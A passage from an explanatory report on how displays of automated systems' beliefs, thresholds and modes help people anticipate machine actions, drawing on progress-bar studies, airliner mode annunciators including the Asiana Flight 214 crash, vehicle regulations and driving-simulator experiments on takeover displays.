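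One remedy is to show both a dial and a number. François's doctoral thesis (2017) reports a second simulator experiment in which a "redundant" speedometer of this kind had the benefits of each format. Compared with the dial alone, it cut the time drivers spent looking away from the road by more than 600 milliseconds, in which a truck travelling at 80 kilometres per hour covers about 13 metres. Schubert's *Dynamic reading of analog and digital displays* (1973) had also found hybrid formats better than either kind alone. Digits are also well established as better for exact values. In *Ergonomics of Electronic Displays* (1981), a study of 400 drivers in the laboratory and on the road, people read digital speedometers more accurately than analogue ones.

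François had 18 truck drivers compare eight gauges and found that horizontal gauges and those with pointers were quicker to read and less distracting. The best designs reduced the time drivers spent looking away from the road by about a quarter of a second. These results favour a point on a line over a filling bar, although the line that Beggs and colleagues draw for their simple trigger would work better if it were horizontal. The experts who used these results to design a dashboard still chose vertical bars for the fuel level because drivers think of a tank as something that fills up.

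In process control, operators supervising industrial plants already use rates of change to anticipate problems. *Comparing Rate-of-Change Cues in Trend Displays for a Process Control System* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2011) explains that they usually infer the rate from a graph of past values. A computer could do the division for a busy driver and show "braking in 6 seconds", but the countdown would be no more accurate than the formula behind it. With the noisy readings above, it might jump from 21 seconds to 6 and back.

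### When the threshold moves

An observer who can read the belief and its rate of change perfectly still can't predict when the system will act without knowing the threshold. *The dynamics of belief* (Beggs and Tucker, 2022) gives an example from hospital triage, the process of deciding which arriving patients to admit. It draws triage as a triangle with corners for beginning triage, discharge and admission. The hospital might admit a patient once the weight on "admit" reaches 0.80 on a quiet day, but require 0.95 on a very busy day.

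Suppose a patient's weight on "admit" is 0.60 and is rising by 0.05 every ten minutes. If the hospital admits patients at 0.80 on a quiet day and 0.95 on a busy one, it would admit this patient after 40 minutes or 70 minutes respectively. The point on the display would follow the same path on both days, so if the threshold isn't marked, a relative watching it could misjudge the admission time by half an hour.

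A fixed scale with the admission threshold drawn as a moving line would let the observer see whether the patient's condition or the hospital's rule had changed. Rescaling the display so that a full bar always means admission, as with the braking bar, would be less clear. If the hospital became busy while the patient's weight stayed at 0.76, the bar would drop from 95% full to 80%, and the patient would seem to have improved. Even with the moving line, the observer would still have to predict where it would go next, which depends on how many other patients arrive.

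In the triage example, staff work through a tree of questions and tests, where each result determines the next question. Beggs and Tucker give every step in the tree its own set of three weights, so the point jumps whenever a result comes in, and one alarming blood test could move it past either threshold. An animation could connect the jumps, but the added movement would contain no information about the patient. In their version, medical staff also make the final decision, so an observer can use the point to predict what the system will recommend but not necessarily what the hospital will do.

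### Smooth evidence and abrupt decisions

Some abruptness is unavoidable when a system has to choose between separate actions. For example, a brake that is either fully on or fully off might be controlled by a belief that can take any value from 0 to 1. If the brake is off at 0 and on at 1, it must switch somewhere in between, and a tiny change in belief at that point reverses the decision. Because the brake can't be half on, the only continuous rules for it are "always on" and "always off".

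When a system can't act partially, as when it admits patients, locks accounts or launches lifeboats, a continuous display can show that a decision is close without showing which way it will go. Suppose a car coasts until its belief reaches 0.9 and then brakes. Readings of 0.899 and 0.901 look identical on a bar, but the car is coasting at the first and braking at the second. If the belief hovers around 0.88, an observer can only say that the car might brake at any moment or not at all. Beggs and Tucker's racing car avoids this problem by slowing gradually as the weight on "curve" increases.

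A single threshold also causes flicker. Beggs and Tucker describe an offender who could be in jail or on probation, depending on a good-behaviour score between 0 and 1. With one threshold, someone whose score hovered around it might move between jail and probation every day. They therefore use two thresholds, a and a higher value, b. An offender in jail moves to probation when the score rises to b, and one on probation returns to jail when it falls to a. Offenders with scores between a and b stay where they are.

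Engineers call this *hysteresis*, and household thermostats use it to stop a boiler from switching on and off every few seconds. Beggs and Tucker model it with catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how gradual changes produce sudden effects. On their graph, a jail curve and a probation curve overlap between a and b. As a prisoner's score improves, the prisoner moves along the jail curve until it ends at b, then drops onto the probation curve. The prisoner returns to the jail curve only if the score falls to a, where the probation curve ends.

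With two thresholds, however, the score alone no longer determines what happens next. Let a be 0.4 and b be 0.7, and consider two offenders who both score 0.55, one in jail and the other on probation. If both scores fall to 0.35, only the one on probation moves to jail. If both rise to 0.75, only the one in jail moves to probation. In the simplest drawing, the score alone sets the point's position on a line from "jail" to "probation", so the point is in the same place for both people. An observer also needs a mode label to know which threshold applies.

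The scoring rule makes a move to probation much easier to predict from the display than a return to jail. Each recorded incident of bad behaviour lowers the score, and the deduction then fades with time. If a prisoner stays out of trouble, the score therefore rises smoothly towards b, and an observer could estimate the date of the move to probation. A return to jail may come without warning, because one serious incident could take the score from 0.8 to 0.3 in a day.

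### Predicting from labels

Some labels, unlike a traffic light's colours, have no fixed order. People can still use them to predict the next action, because they learn from experience how long each label lasts and what usually follows it. Suppose a security program changes its label from "monitoring" to "checking" when it detects an odd login. Staff know from past cases that a check takes between 8 and 12 seconds, and that the program then locks the account 70% of the time and otherwise returns to "monitoring". When the label changes to "checking", they can predict at least 8 seconds ahead that the program will probably lock the account.

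The label would sometimes help an observer predict the next action better than a bar would. If the outcome depends on the last test, the program's belief might stay near 0.5 for ten seconds and then jump to 0.95. The bar would give no warning of the jump, but an observer who saw the label and knew how long a check usually takes would be ready for it.

The prediction depends on regular timing. Suppose checks last 10 seconds on average but are just as likely to end in the next second no matter how long they have run. Someone who has waited 20 seconds should still expect to wait another 10. The label still indicates what may happen next, but gives only a rough idea of when.

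Observers can also predict the end of a check more precisely if they saw the label change. Someone who looks up partway through knows only that the check will end within the next 12 seconds. A timer beside the label would solve this, but it would add a continuous element to a discrete display. It would still not make the 70% figure specific to the current case. If the evidence in this case already points towards an innocent explanation, a belief display can show that, whereas an observer relying on the label and the records would still think a lock likely.

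### Lessons from progress bars

The most familiar continuous display is the computer progress bar, which normally only advances and is full when a task is finished. A belief indicator, however, can fall as easily as it rises, and the system may never act. Observers used to progress bars might wrongly assume that a half-full belief bar will keep filling.

In *Using Percent-Done Progress Indicators to Enhance User Interfaces*, Myers (1985) argued that progress bars let people estimate when a task will finish and plan their time. In the accompanying experiment, 48 people each used two versions of a simplified transport management program. Participants rated versions with progress indicators significantly higher, and 86.1% said they liked the indicators. Their average rating for usefulness was 2.94 on a scale from 1, "very useful", to 9, "useless, annoying". This is good evidence that people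 want such displays, but it doesn't show that they can use them to make predictions, because Myers measured attitudes rather than the accuracy of anyone's estimates.

Later experiments found that a progress bar's movement distorts people's sense of time. In *Rethinking the Progress Bar*, Harrison, Amento and colleagues (2007) showed 22 people pairs of bars and asked which felt faster. Every bar took 5.5 seconds, but the bars moved in nine different ways. Bars that accelerated towards the end felt faster than a steady one. Pauses made a bar feel slower, especially near the end. Participants also favoured the first bar in a pair, which they chose as faster in 38% of comparisons, compared with 26% for the second.

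Wang, Kang and Rau (2022), in *The Magic of Slow-to-Fast and Constant*, measured the size of the distortion. Their 20 participants compared five-second bars of changing speed with a steady bar. After each answer, the computer adjusted the steady bar's duration until the two seemed equally long. A bar that slowed down felt as long as a steady bar lasting 5.67 seconds, an error of 13%. A bar that sped up felt as long as one lasting 5.10 seconds, which was not significantly different from five seconds. Harrison and colleagues had instead found that bars that sped up felt faster than steady ones, and that bars that slowed down felt about as fast as steady ones. In both studies, bars that sped up felt faster than bars that slowed down.

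Other research seems to show the opposite. *The impact of progress indicators on task completion* describes an experiment with online questionnaires in which more people gave up if the indicator moved slowly at first. Wang and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which people were more patient with indicators that started fast and then slowed. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to imprecise methods, but the studies also measured different things. People who judge a wait afterwards seem to give extra weight to how it ended, which people deciding whether to continue have not yet seen.

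The questionnaire result is more relevant to anticipation because it suggests that people extrapolate from early movement and act on their estimates. But they may have just found slow progress discouraging. None of these experiments asked people to predict when a bar would fill, so the 13% error may not apply to predictions. The choice between a moving display and a fixed one may also affect how long people think they have. Hurter, Cowan and colleagues report in *Active Progress Bar* that earlier research found waits seemed shorter with moving graphics than with a static message or a count of the seconds left.

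Designers can exploit these effects by decorating progress bars with moving stripes. In *Faster Progress Bars*, Harrison, Yeo and Hudson (2010) found that stripes moving backwards while slowing down worked best, reducing perceived duration by 11%. The bar's length remained accurate, so the stripes changed only how long the wait felt.

In their 2007 paper, Harrison and colleagues also proposed altering the displayed progress, either by holding back some early progress to cover later pauses or by understating progress at the start and speeding up the bar towards the end. They recommended this only for tasks of uncertain length, such as reorganising a hard disk, and not for predictable ones such as copying a file.

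Making a bar accelerate is a fairly harmless deception for someone waiting for a disk, but it would defeat the purpose of a display meant to help an observer anticipate an intervention. Suppose a belief rises steadily to its threshold in 10 seconds, but the bar shows the square of the fraction completed. After 5 seconds the bar is 25% full and growing by 10 percentage points per second. An observer who extrapolates from this will expect the action in another 7.5 seconds, when it is only 5 seconds away. Explaining a stall is a more honest way to make it tolerable. In *Information technology progress indicators* (2016), participants viewed a stalling bar more favourably when a message explained the stall.

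*The Signal Rail* (Grella, 2026) specifies a one-line status display for conversational AI agents and prohibits it from showing invented progress. The display may show a percentage only if the underlying program reports real progress. When small fluctuations lower the reported value, the bar stays at its highest value so far, which Grella accepts can briefly overstate progress. This rule suits a task that is bound to finish, but it would be a mistake for a belief. If the brake's estimate reached 0.85 and then fell to 0.30 because the van pulled away, a bar that held its highest value would still show a car about to brake.

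## What do mode labels tell people, and why are mode changes missed?

Airline pilots have used mode labels for decades, and researchers have tracked pilots' eyes as they used them. The labels mainly describe the autopilot, which steers the aircraft, and the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust. Pilots choose modes on a control panel, usually just below the windscreen. They read the result on the *flight mode annunciator*, a strip of abbreviations at the top of each pilot's main flight display. The strip has separate entries for speed, for turning, and for climbing or descending.

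Five labels from Boeing's 747 and 777 give an idea of what pilots have to know:

| Label | What the automation does |
|---|---|
| SPD | The autothrottle adjusts thrust to keep a selected speed |
| HOLD | The autothrottle leaves thrust wherever the pilot has put the levers |
| FLCH SPD ("flight level change") | The aircraft climbs or descends to a selected altitude |
| VNAV PTH | The aircraft follows a programmed vertical path, including the descent |
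| VNAV ALT | The aircraft stays level and does not start the programmed descent |

In cruise, the labels VNAV PTH and VNAV ALT differ only in what the aircraft will do next. Aircraft in both modes fly level, so their altitude and speed readings can be identical. At the point where the descent should begin, an aircraft in VNAV PTH descends, while one in VNAV ALT stays level. A pilot who reads and understands the label can predict this long before any other instrument moves.

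The annunciator also shows *armed* modes, which are ready but not yet in control. They show pilots what the autopilot will do next, but not exactly when.

### How a mode changes without a command

Some mode changes are part of a mode's normal operation. When an aircraft climbing in FLCH SPD reaches the selected altitude, it levels off and the label changes. Others are side effects of something the pilot does for another reason. On the 747-400, entering a new cruise altitude in the flight computer can switch the mode from VNAV PTH to VNAV ALT, and the aircraft will then miss its descent unless the pilot takes a further step. On the 777, moving the thrust levers by hand can put the autothrottle into HOLD.

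*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a presentation on Boeing's research, listed among its concerns that modes can change without pilot input and that pilots select a mode on one panel but should check it on a separate annunciator. A pilot who has just pressed a button may reasonably feel that the job is done and not check the annunciator.

An aircraft can also do opposite things under the same label. If the selected altitude is 3,000 feet, an aircraft in FLCH SPD will descend from 5,000 feet but climb from 2,000. In HOLD, the aircraft may slow down or speed up, depending on where the pilot left the levers. To predict what the aircraft will do, the pilot has to combine the label with a setting shown somewhere else.

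Mistakes about modes lead to *automation surprises*, in which a system does something its user did not expect. In *The integrated mode management interface*, Hutchins therefore counts anticipating the system's own mode changes as part of a pilot's job, along with selecting modes and understanding their consequences.

### How often pilots look

Sarter's (2024) *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reviews the eye-tracking evidence. In one experiment (Björklund et al., 2006), 12 professional pilots flew an hour-long route from Amsterdam to London in a Boeing 737 simulator. The modes changed 418 times, and the automation initiated 171 of those changes. Pilots looked at the new label within 10 seconds for 47% of the changes and after 10 to 20 seconds for another 13%. They never looked at it for the remaining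 40%.

The pilots checked mode changes made by the automation about as often as those they made themselves. This is worrying because the label may be their first notice of an automatic change, whereas they already know what they asked for when they select a mode.

An airliner has two pilots, so one may catch what the other misses. In this experiment, the pilot flying checked 56% of mode changes and the other pilot checked 65%. If their lapses were independent, both would miss about 15% of changes (0.44 × 0.35). The true figure is probably higher, because both pilots tend to be busy at the same time.

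In a 2007 study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, 20 experienced 747-400 pilots spent 2.5% of their time looking at the annunciator, with an average glance of 0.40 seconds, which works out to about one glance every 16 seconds. During simulated approaches in a 2015 experiment by Dill and Young, the pilots flying looked every 9.5 seconds on average and their colleagues every 4.1 seconds. Pilots seem to look at the labels fairly often, but not reliably when a label changes.

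### Looking without noticing

The 2007 study also tested whether pilots understood what they saw. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Three times, the experimenters replaced a label with one that did not belong in that phase of flight. Each time, 10 to 12 pilots looked at the annunciator, but only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed that the label was wrong.

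This was an unusually hard test. The false labels did not affect how the aircraft flew, so no other instrument could have alerted the pilots. The person in the other pilot's seat was acting partly as an experimenter, which removed a normal source of help.

In a second test, the experimenters arranged a change of cruise altitude that put the aircraft into VNAV ALT, so that it would not descend on schedule. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, report that only 4 of the 20 pilots restored VNAV PTH in time. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain why. Nine of the other 16, more than half, had looked at VNAV ALT and done nothing about it, so at least in this case, a more eye-catching label would not have prevented their failures.

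Mumaw and Billman give several reasons why pilots may look at a mode change without noticing it. Their minds wander, their attention may be on a radio call, and people often fail to see things they don't expect. Pilots also sometimes notice movement at the edge of their vision without looking directly at it. Björklund's 40% is therefore the share of mode changes that pilots didn't look at, which may differ from the share they didn't notice. Short text is hard to read in peripheral vision, however, so a pilot who noticed a flicker on the annunciator would probably still have to look at it to learn the new mode.

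Memory tests suggest that pilots retain little of what they read on mode labels. In a 2001 study by Diez and colleagues, five pilots flew two scenarios on a desktop simulator, with six interruptions to ask what they remembered. They recalled altitude, airspeed and engine power quite accurately. They could also say whether some automation mode was engaged, but often not which one.

Pilots' priorities are partly sensible, because height and speed determine whether an aircraft is safe, whatever the annunciator shows, and pilots can often infer the mode from how the aircraft moves. But pilots who rely on this strategy can detect a wrong mode only after it has begun to have an effect. In the VNAV ALT case, the aircraft's movement doesn't change, and that is what surprises the pilots.

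### The crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul was approaching San Francisco in clear weather with 291 passengers. A captain still training on the 777 was flying, an instructor captain was monitoring him, and a third pilot was observing. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the crew managed the descent poorly after air traffic control asked them to keep up their speed. Five nautical miles from the runway, they were well above the normal approach path.

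The pilot flying selected FLCH SPD. According to the investigators, he thought this mode would minimise thrust and help the aircraft descend and slow down (Rosenkrans, 2015, *Lasting Impact*). He had apparently forgotten that, less than a minute earlier, he had set the selected altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was already below that altitude, so it started to climb.

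The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it did not control the speed. He had not called out his selection of FLCH SPD, as the airline's procedures required, and the instructor was probably busy with the wing flaps. None of the three pilots noticed the change to HOLD.

| Event | What the annunciator showed | What the crew understood |
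|---|---|---|
| The pilot flying selects a new mode | FLCH SPD | He expects a faster descent, and the others do not notice the selection |
| He pulls the levers to idle | HOLD, in green | Nobody notices, and he believes the autothrottle will resume controlling speed |
| Speed falls below the selected 137 knots | HOLD | The crew still believe the autothrottle is looking after the speed |

At 500 feet, the aircraft was close to the correct height and had just slowed to the correct speed, so those two readings alone would have looked reassuring. But the engines were idling, the speed was dropping quickly, and the aircraft was sinking at about 1,200 feet per minute when it should have been sinking at about 700. The airline's rules required the crew to abandon such an approach, but they continued.

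After the speed fell below 137 knots, the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the problem and the pilot flying took at least 24. The instructor pushed the levers forward after 28 seconds, when the aircraft was below 100 feet and could no longer climb away. Its landing gear and tail hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three passengers died and 49 people were seriously injured.

The label was right throughout, so display reliability, in the terms used earlier, was high. Automation reliability was also high in the narrow sense that the equipment worked as designed. In *Automation exceptions and flight path management*, Cox, the NTSB's operations investigator on the case, explains that all three pilots mistakenly expected the 777 autothrottle's "wakeup" feature to protect them. The feature normally engages the autothrottle when the aircraft gets too slow, but it does not work in HOLD.

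So even if the pilot flying had read the label, he might not have seen the danger. Many other 777 pilots the investigators interviewed did not know about the exception either. Boeing's manual was unclear about it, the airline's training slides left it out, and its simulator demonstration showed only the wakeup feature working. One instructor had come across the exception himself and taught it to his students, including the pilot flying, but the warning was never added to the company's manuals.

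The crew missed the changed word, but they also missed the airspeed scale moving steadily downwards in front of each pilot, so the accident is not a strong argument for continuous displays. The NTSB blamed expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation for the poor monitoring of speed. People who believe that a machine is taking care of something check it less, whether the display is a moving scale or a word.

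Cox argues that the crew's first priority was to correct the aircraft's path and speed, whatever the autothrottle was doing, a remedy that has little to do with labels. Asiana wanted its pilots to use as much automation as possible, and the NTSB recommended more manual flying. Cox also cites a report by the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which advised airlines to write their policies around managing the flight path rather than the automated systems. Pilots who put the flight path first would still benefit from a clear label, because they would see sooner which tasks they had to do themselves.

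### The case for labels

The crew most needed to know that nobody was controlling the speed. A label shows a yes-or-no fact like this better than a bar does. In a car, a driver who sees a bar at 60% confidence still doesn't know whether they should be steering. A label such as "you are driving" makes this clear, provided that the driver sees it and that it is true.

Labels are also quick to read. In the 2007 study, the average glance at the annunciator took two-thirds as long as a glance at the other instruments on the same display. Sarter suggests that mode labels may be easy to interpret, and notes that in the experiment by Dill and Young, looks of more than eight seconds were rare and occurred when pilots seemed unsure what a label meant. Alternatively, the glances may be short because pilots barely process a word they expect to see.

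The third advantage is that people can check a label against a rule. An airline can require the pilot who changes a mode to say its name aloud and the other pilot to confirm it on the annunciator. It can also list the modes that are acceptable on final approach. Inspectors can then use recordings to check whether crews followed the procedure, as the NTSB did when it identified the missed callouts on Flight 214. To write a similar rule for a moving bar, the airline would have to choose a value at which the crew must act, which would divide the bar into two categories.

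A callout also gives the second pilot a chance to hear about a mode change while looking elsewhere. Callouts help least with automatic changes, because somebody has to see the new label before calling it out.

### What the law requires

Section 25.1329 of the US airworthiness standards for airliners, which covers flight guidance systems, requires a display of the current mode, including armed modes, transitions and reversions (automatic changes to another mode). The position of a selector switch does not meet this requirement. That makes sense in light of Flight 214, because a switch shows the mode the pilot last selected, which may not be the mode the system is in now. The section also requires designers to minimise confusion about how the system behaves.

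The same section requires a caution to both pilots when the autothrottle disengages. In HOLD, the 777's autothrottle stops moving the levers but remains nominally engaged, and the crew of Flight 214 saw only the word HOLD in green. Section 25.1322, on alerts, reserves red for warnings that need an immediate response and amber or yellow for cautions. Green therefore marked HOLD as a normal condition, which it was to the designers, but it was the most important information on the display during that approach.

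For cars, many countries follow regulations from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Two of them divide responsibility differently:

- Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car does the driving until it issues a takeover request. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157*. As first adopted, it requires a dedicated visual signal for as long as the system is active, including an indication that drivers can notice at the edge of their vision. That indication must change, for example by flashing or turning a different colour, when the car issues a takeover request. The car must also switch off any film or other unrelated activity on its built-in screens.
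- Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) took effect in September 2024. Its introduction makes drivers responsible for control at all times and requires them to monitor both the road and the system permanently.

The two kinds of car may behave identically on a motorway for an hour, but they differ in whether the driver may stop watching. The driver cannot tell this from the car's movement. The distinction is like the one between VNAV PTH and VNAV ALT, and a label is the natural way to show it.

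The UN's vehicle regulators adopted a new series of amendments to Regulation 171 in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). At the same meetings they approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. When such a vehicle has nobody at the wheel, there is no driver to read a dashboard label, and any supervisor who needs to know the mode will be somewhere else.

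### What a better label would show

These rules mostly concern which mode is active and when it changes. In their heuristics for systems that work jointly with people, Jalaeian and colleagues add that a display should show how the system works in the current mode, what its goals are, and what conditions will make it switch to another mode. They also say the display should keep the current mode visible at all times and give clear notice when it changes.

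The 777's HOLD label met the first of these requirements and left the rest to the pilot's memory. The missing information would have looked something like this:

| What the heuristic asks for | In the case of HOLD |
|---|---|
| Current mode | Autothrottle in HOLD |
| How it works | Thrust stays where the pilot puts the levers |
| Goal | Let the pilot set thrust by hand, with no target speed |
| Conditions for the next change | Switches to SPD if the autopilot and both flight directors are off, but not because the speed is low |

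The last row could have mattered on Flight 214. Each pilot has a switch for a flight director, a display that shows how to steer. *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the NTSB's investigation, explains that the crew turned each flight director off during the approach, but the two were never off at the same time. If they had been, the autothrottle would have gone into SPD and kept the aircraft at 137 knots. The pilots did not know that turning both off would do this.

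Two further heuristics are to give people enough cues to predict what the automation will do next, and to reveal mismatches between the system and the world, even those the system cannot detect. Jalaeian and colleagues give the example of mud on a self-driving car's sensors, which might make a clear road register as full of obstacles. The car could not reliably report this error, but a driver who saw the supposed obstacles next to the real view could spot it. On Flight 214, the equivalent would have been to show the falling speed together with the fact that nothing was controlling it. Designers have proposed doing this on the 777 with a green border around each flight value that the automation currently controls. If the automation were not controlling speed, the border would be missing from the place where pilots already look for their speed.

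It is still unclear whether such additions reduce missed mode changes. A pilot who looks at the annunciator for 0.4 seconds cannot read four lines of text, and the heuristics also include avoiding needless interruptions. A workable compromise might be to always show who controls the speed, and to add the conditions for the next change only when the aircraft is close to meeting them. Designers would need a complete list of those conditions, and Boeing's manuals for 777 crews omitted the one involving the flight director switches.

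## Do continuous displays help drivers anticipate the limits of automation?

Automation in cars can reach its limits within seconds, for example when lane markings disappear or the car in front brakes harder than the automation can. A driver who has to take over should benefit more from a display that shows the limit approaching than from a label that changes only when the limit is reached. Researchers have tested this in driving simulators, with mixed results. Few of the experiments changed only the form of the display, so interpreting their results requires knowing what each one compared.

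### A confidence bar and a road symbol

The Iowa study by Gaspar and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. They divided 60 drivers into three groups. The first saw only the green road symbol, the second also saw the confidence bar with its three settings, and the third saw the bar and heard a chime when it turned yellow, five seconds before a takeover request.

Each driver spent about 40 minutes on a simulated motorway, mostly answering trivia questions on a tablet while the car drove itself at 65 miles per hour. Eight times, the car lost track of the lane lines and drifted towards the hard shoulder. The car issued a takeover request in six of these failures. In the other two, known as silent failures, it issued no request and the bar stayed full.

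The table compares each bar group with the drivers who had only the symbol. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the displays had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | Bar only | Bar and chime |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up after the request | faster (p = 0.018) | faster (p = 0.0004) |
| Taking over | not clearly faster | faster (p = 0.009) |
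| First steering movement | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Reported trust and comfort | lower | lower |

The bar alone made drivers look up sooner but did not clearly make them take over sooner. The chime did, and drivers who had it also took over sooner than those with the silent bar (p = 0.003).

A second test on the same drivers showed even more clearly that how soon drivers look up is a poor measure of how soon they take over. In half of the failures with a takeover request, the tablet went black 0.3 seconds before the request. Drivers then looked up sooner but took over later, perhaps because the blank screen confused them.

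The drivers with only the symbol seemed to steer slightly sooner, although the difference was not significant. Gaspar and colleagues suggest that these drivers may have grabbed the wheel by instinct, or that the groups may have differed in whether they looked first at the dashboard or at the road.

All these times are measured from the takeover request, but a driver who anticipated the failure would act before the request. Across the three groups, drivers acted before it 25 times in about 360 opportunities.

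Drivers did worse in the silent failures, when the car did not detect the problem and gave no alert. Each of the 60 drivers faced two of these, and only one driver handled both in time. In 63 of the 120 silent failures, the driver looked up only after the simulator had jerked the car back into its lane. Drivers were asked afterwards how likely they would have been to take over without an alert, and their average answer was near the middle of the scale, which was far too optimistic. The bar could not help them because it showed the car's confidence, and the car had not detected the problem.

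Any benefits are hard to attribute to continuity, because the bar was really a graded display and gave its users extra information. A lamp that turned yellow five seconds before the request might have worked just as well. The group that did best also had a chime, which is a discrete signal. In the journal version, Shull and colleagues conclude only that the combination of bar and chime "may improve" takeovers.

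The lower trust among bar users is just as hard to interpret. Four times during the drive, their bar turned yellow for five seconds and then recovered, which Gaspar and colleagues call a false alarm. The symbol group had no equivalent. Yellow also came before six real failures, so it led to a takeover request only 60% of the time. Bar users may have trusted the car less because the bar annoyed them, or because they judged the car's reliability more accurately, given that it failed eight times in 40 minutes. Gaspar and colleagues favour the second explanation, but testing it would have required a group whose bar gave no false alarms.

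"False alarm" is also an odd name for what the bar did. If a car's confidence briefly drops and then recovers, a bar that falls and rises shows this correctly. It is a false alarm only if drivers treat yellow as a warning, which is easy to do when the bar has just three settings.

### A shape that shows the limits of cruise control

Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, tested a continuous display. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed but slows down to keep a set gap from the car in front. The version in their simulator kept a gap of 1.5 seconds and could brake at up to 0.28 g (about 2.7 metres per second squared), a third of the car's braking power. If the car in front braked much harder than that, the driver had to intervene.

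The display was a yellow shape on a small dashboard screen. Three quantities controlled it:

- *Time headway* is the gap divided by the driver's own speed. It set the shape's vertical position, so the shape sank as the gap closed.
- *Closing speed* is the driver's speed minus the speed of the car in front. It set the width.
- *Inverse time to collision* is the closing speed divided by the gap. It set the height.

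Time to collision would be an awkward scale. It is infinite when two cars travel at the same speed, because they will never collide, and becomes finite as soon as the car in front slows slightly. Its inverse starts at zero and grows smoothly as the danger increases.

The following invented figures are for a driver travelling at 25 metres per second, or 90 kilometres per hour.

| Situation | Gap | Speed of car in front | Time headway | Closing speed | Inverse time to collision |
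|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following steadily | 37.5 m | 25 m/s | 1.5 s | 0 m/s | 0 per second |
| Car in front slows | 35 m | 20 m/s | 1.4 s | 5 m/s | 0.14 per second |
| Car in front brakes hard | 30 m | 10 m/s | 1.2 s | 15 m/s | 0.50 per second |

Between the first row and the last, the shape would sink a little and grow much wider and taller. If the car in front then held its speed, the least braking that would avoid a collision is

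braking needed = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

The braking needed is 0.36 metres per second squared (0.04 g) in the second row, which the cruise control can easily manage, and 3.75 metres per second squared (0.38 g) in the third, which is beyond its limit. The formula can also be written as half the closing speed multiplied by the inverse time to collision, so a triangle whose width and height are proportional to those two quantities has an area proportional to the braking needed.

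Seppelt and Lee drew the limits as fixed dashed lines. A line near the bottom marked a headway of 1.5 seconds, and two slanting lines marked the cruise control's maximum braking. A driver could see how near the shape was to those lines and how fast it was approaching them.

The display also had a discrete element. While the driver was closing on the car in front or matching its speed, the shape was a triangle pointing down, like a "give way" sign. When the car in front pulled away, the shape became a trapezoid. Drivers could tell the two shapes apart at a glance without judging sizes.

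The display used a different signal for rain because rain weakened the radar. As the rain got heavier, the shape faded from bright yellow to pale yellow and then to grey. When the radar lost the car in front, the shape froze, and when the radar detected the car again, the shape jumped to its new position.

### What drivers did with the shape

Seppelt and Lee had 24 drivers each complete four 20-minute drives, two of them with cruise control available. Half the drivers saw the shape, and the rest had no display. The experimenters told the first group that the shape showed speed and distance and pointed out the lines, but did not explain what the lines meant, so these drivers had to learn that by watching.

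In heavy traffic, the car in front repeatedly braked harder than the cruise control could. Drivers without the display took longer to brake as these failures became more severe. Drivers with the display braked sooner, took about the same time at every severity, and kept a longer gap. They had no collisions, while the other group had five. That difference was statistically significant, but there were so few drivers that one or two careless people could have caused most of the crashes.

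The best evidence about anticipation comes from when drivers took back control. Seppelt and Lee sorted 163 interventions into eight clusters, according to the gap between the two cars, their speeds and how hard the driver braked. One cluster consisted mainly of interventions made in traffic before the worst braking began. Of its ten interventions in traffic, eight came from drivers with the display.

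The display seems to have prompted a few more early decisions, but most drivers still intervened late. In traffic, 69% of interventions by drivers with the display fell into the clusters that Seppelt and Lee class as unsafe, compared with 78% for drivers without it. Across all the drives, the two groups did not differ significantly in their share of unsafe interventions.

In rain, the display made no measurable difference to how drivers responded to failures. Drivers tended not to use the cruise control in the rain, so there were few failures to respond to. Seppelt and Lee also blame the design, because the fading colour made it harder to notice that the shape had frozen. Freezing the shape is a risky signal in any case, since it looks the same as when the gap is perfectly steady.

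The display did not seem to overload anyone. During the drives, participants listened to descriptions of restaurants and answered questions about them. In rain, those with the display took 2.9 seconds on average to answer, compared with 4.1 seconds for those without it, and were no less accurate. The task involved only listening and speaking, so it did not compete with the display for drivers' visual attention, as using a phone would have.

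Drivers shown the shape also kept a more consistent distance when driving manually. Some of its benefit must therefore have come from measuring the gap to the car in front, which is useful whether or not automation is running. This improves safety, but it is not evidence that people benefit from seeing a machine's internal state.

Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about ordinary driving. Drivers who left the cruise control on met 44 failures in 20 minutes, whereas a real driver might go months without one. The comparison group had a blank screen, because Seppelt and Lee reasoned that the fixed icons in cars of the time, such as the set speed, would not have helped.

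Seppelt and Lee made a fairer comparison in a later study, *Keeping the driver in the loop* (2019), which again used adaptive cruise control, with 48 drivers. The first experiment compared discrete warnings with continuous information about how close the system was to its limits. Drivers with the continuous information used the cruise control more appropriately, acted before failures more often and understood the system better.

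This is the strongest result in favour of continuous displays for drivers, although the two displays again differed in content as well as form. Seppelt's doctoral dissertation, *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback* (2009), also makes the case in terms of content, arguing that drivers need to see how the present situation affects what the automation can do.

In a second experiment, Seppelt and Lee compared a visual display, an auditory display and a combination of the two. The combination worked best. They warn that a display's complexity, and whether it uses sight or sound, determine how much of a driver's attention it takes.

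### A bar that nobody needs to look at

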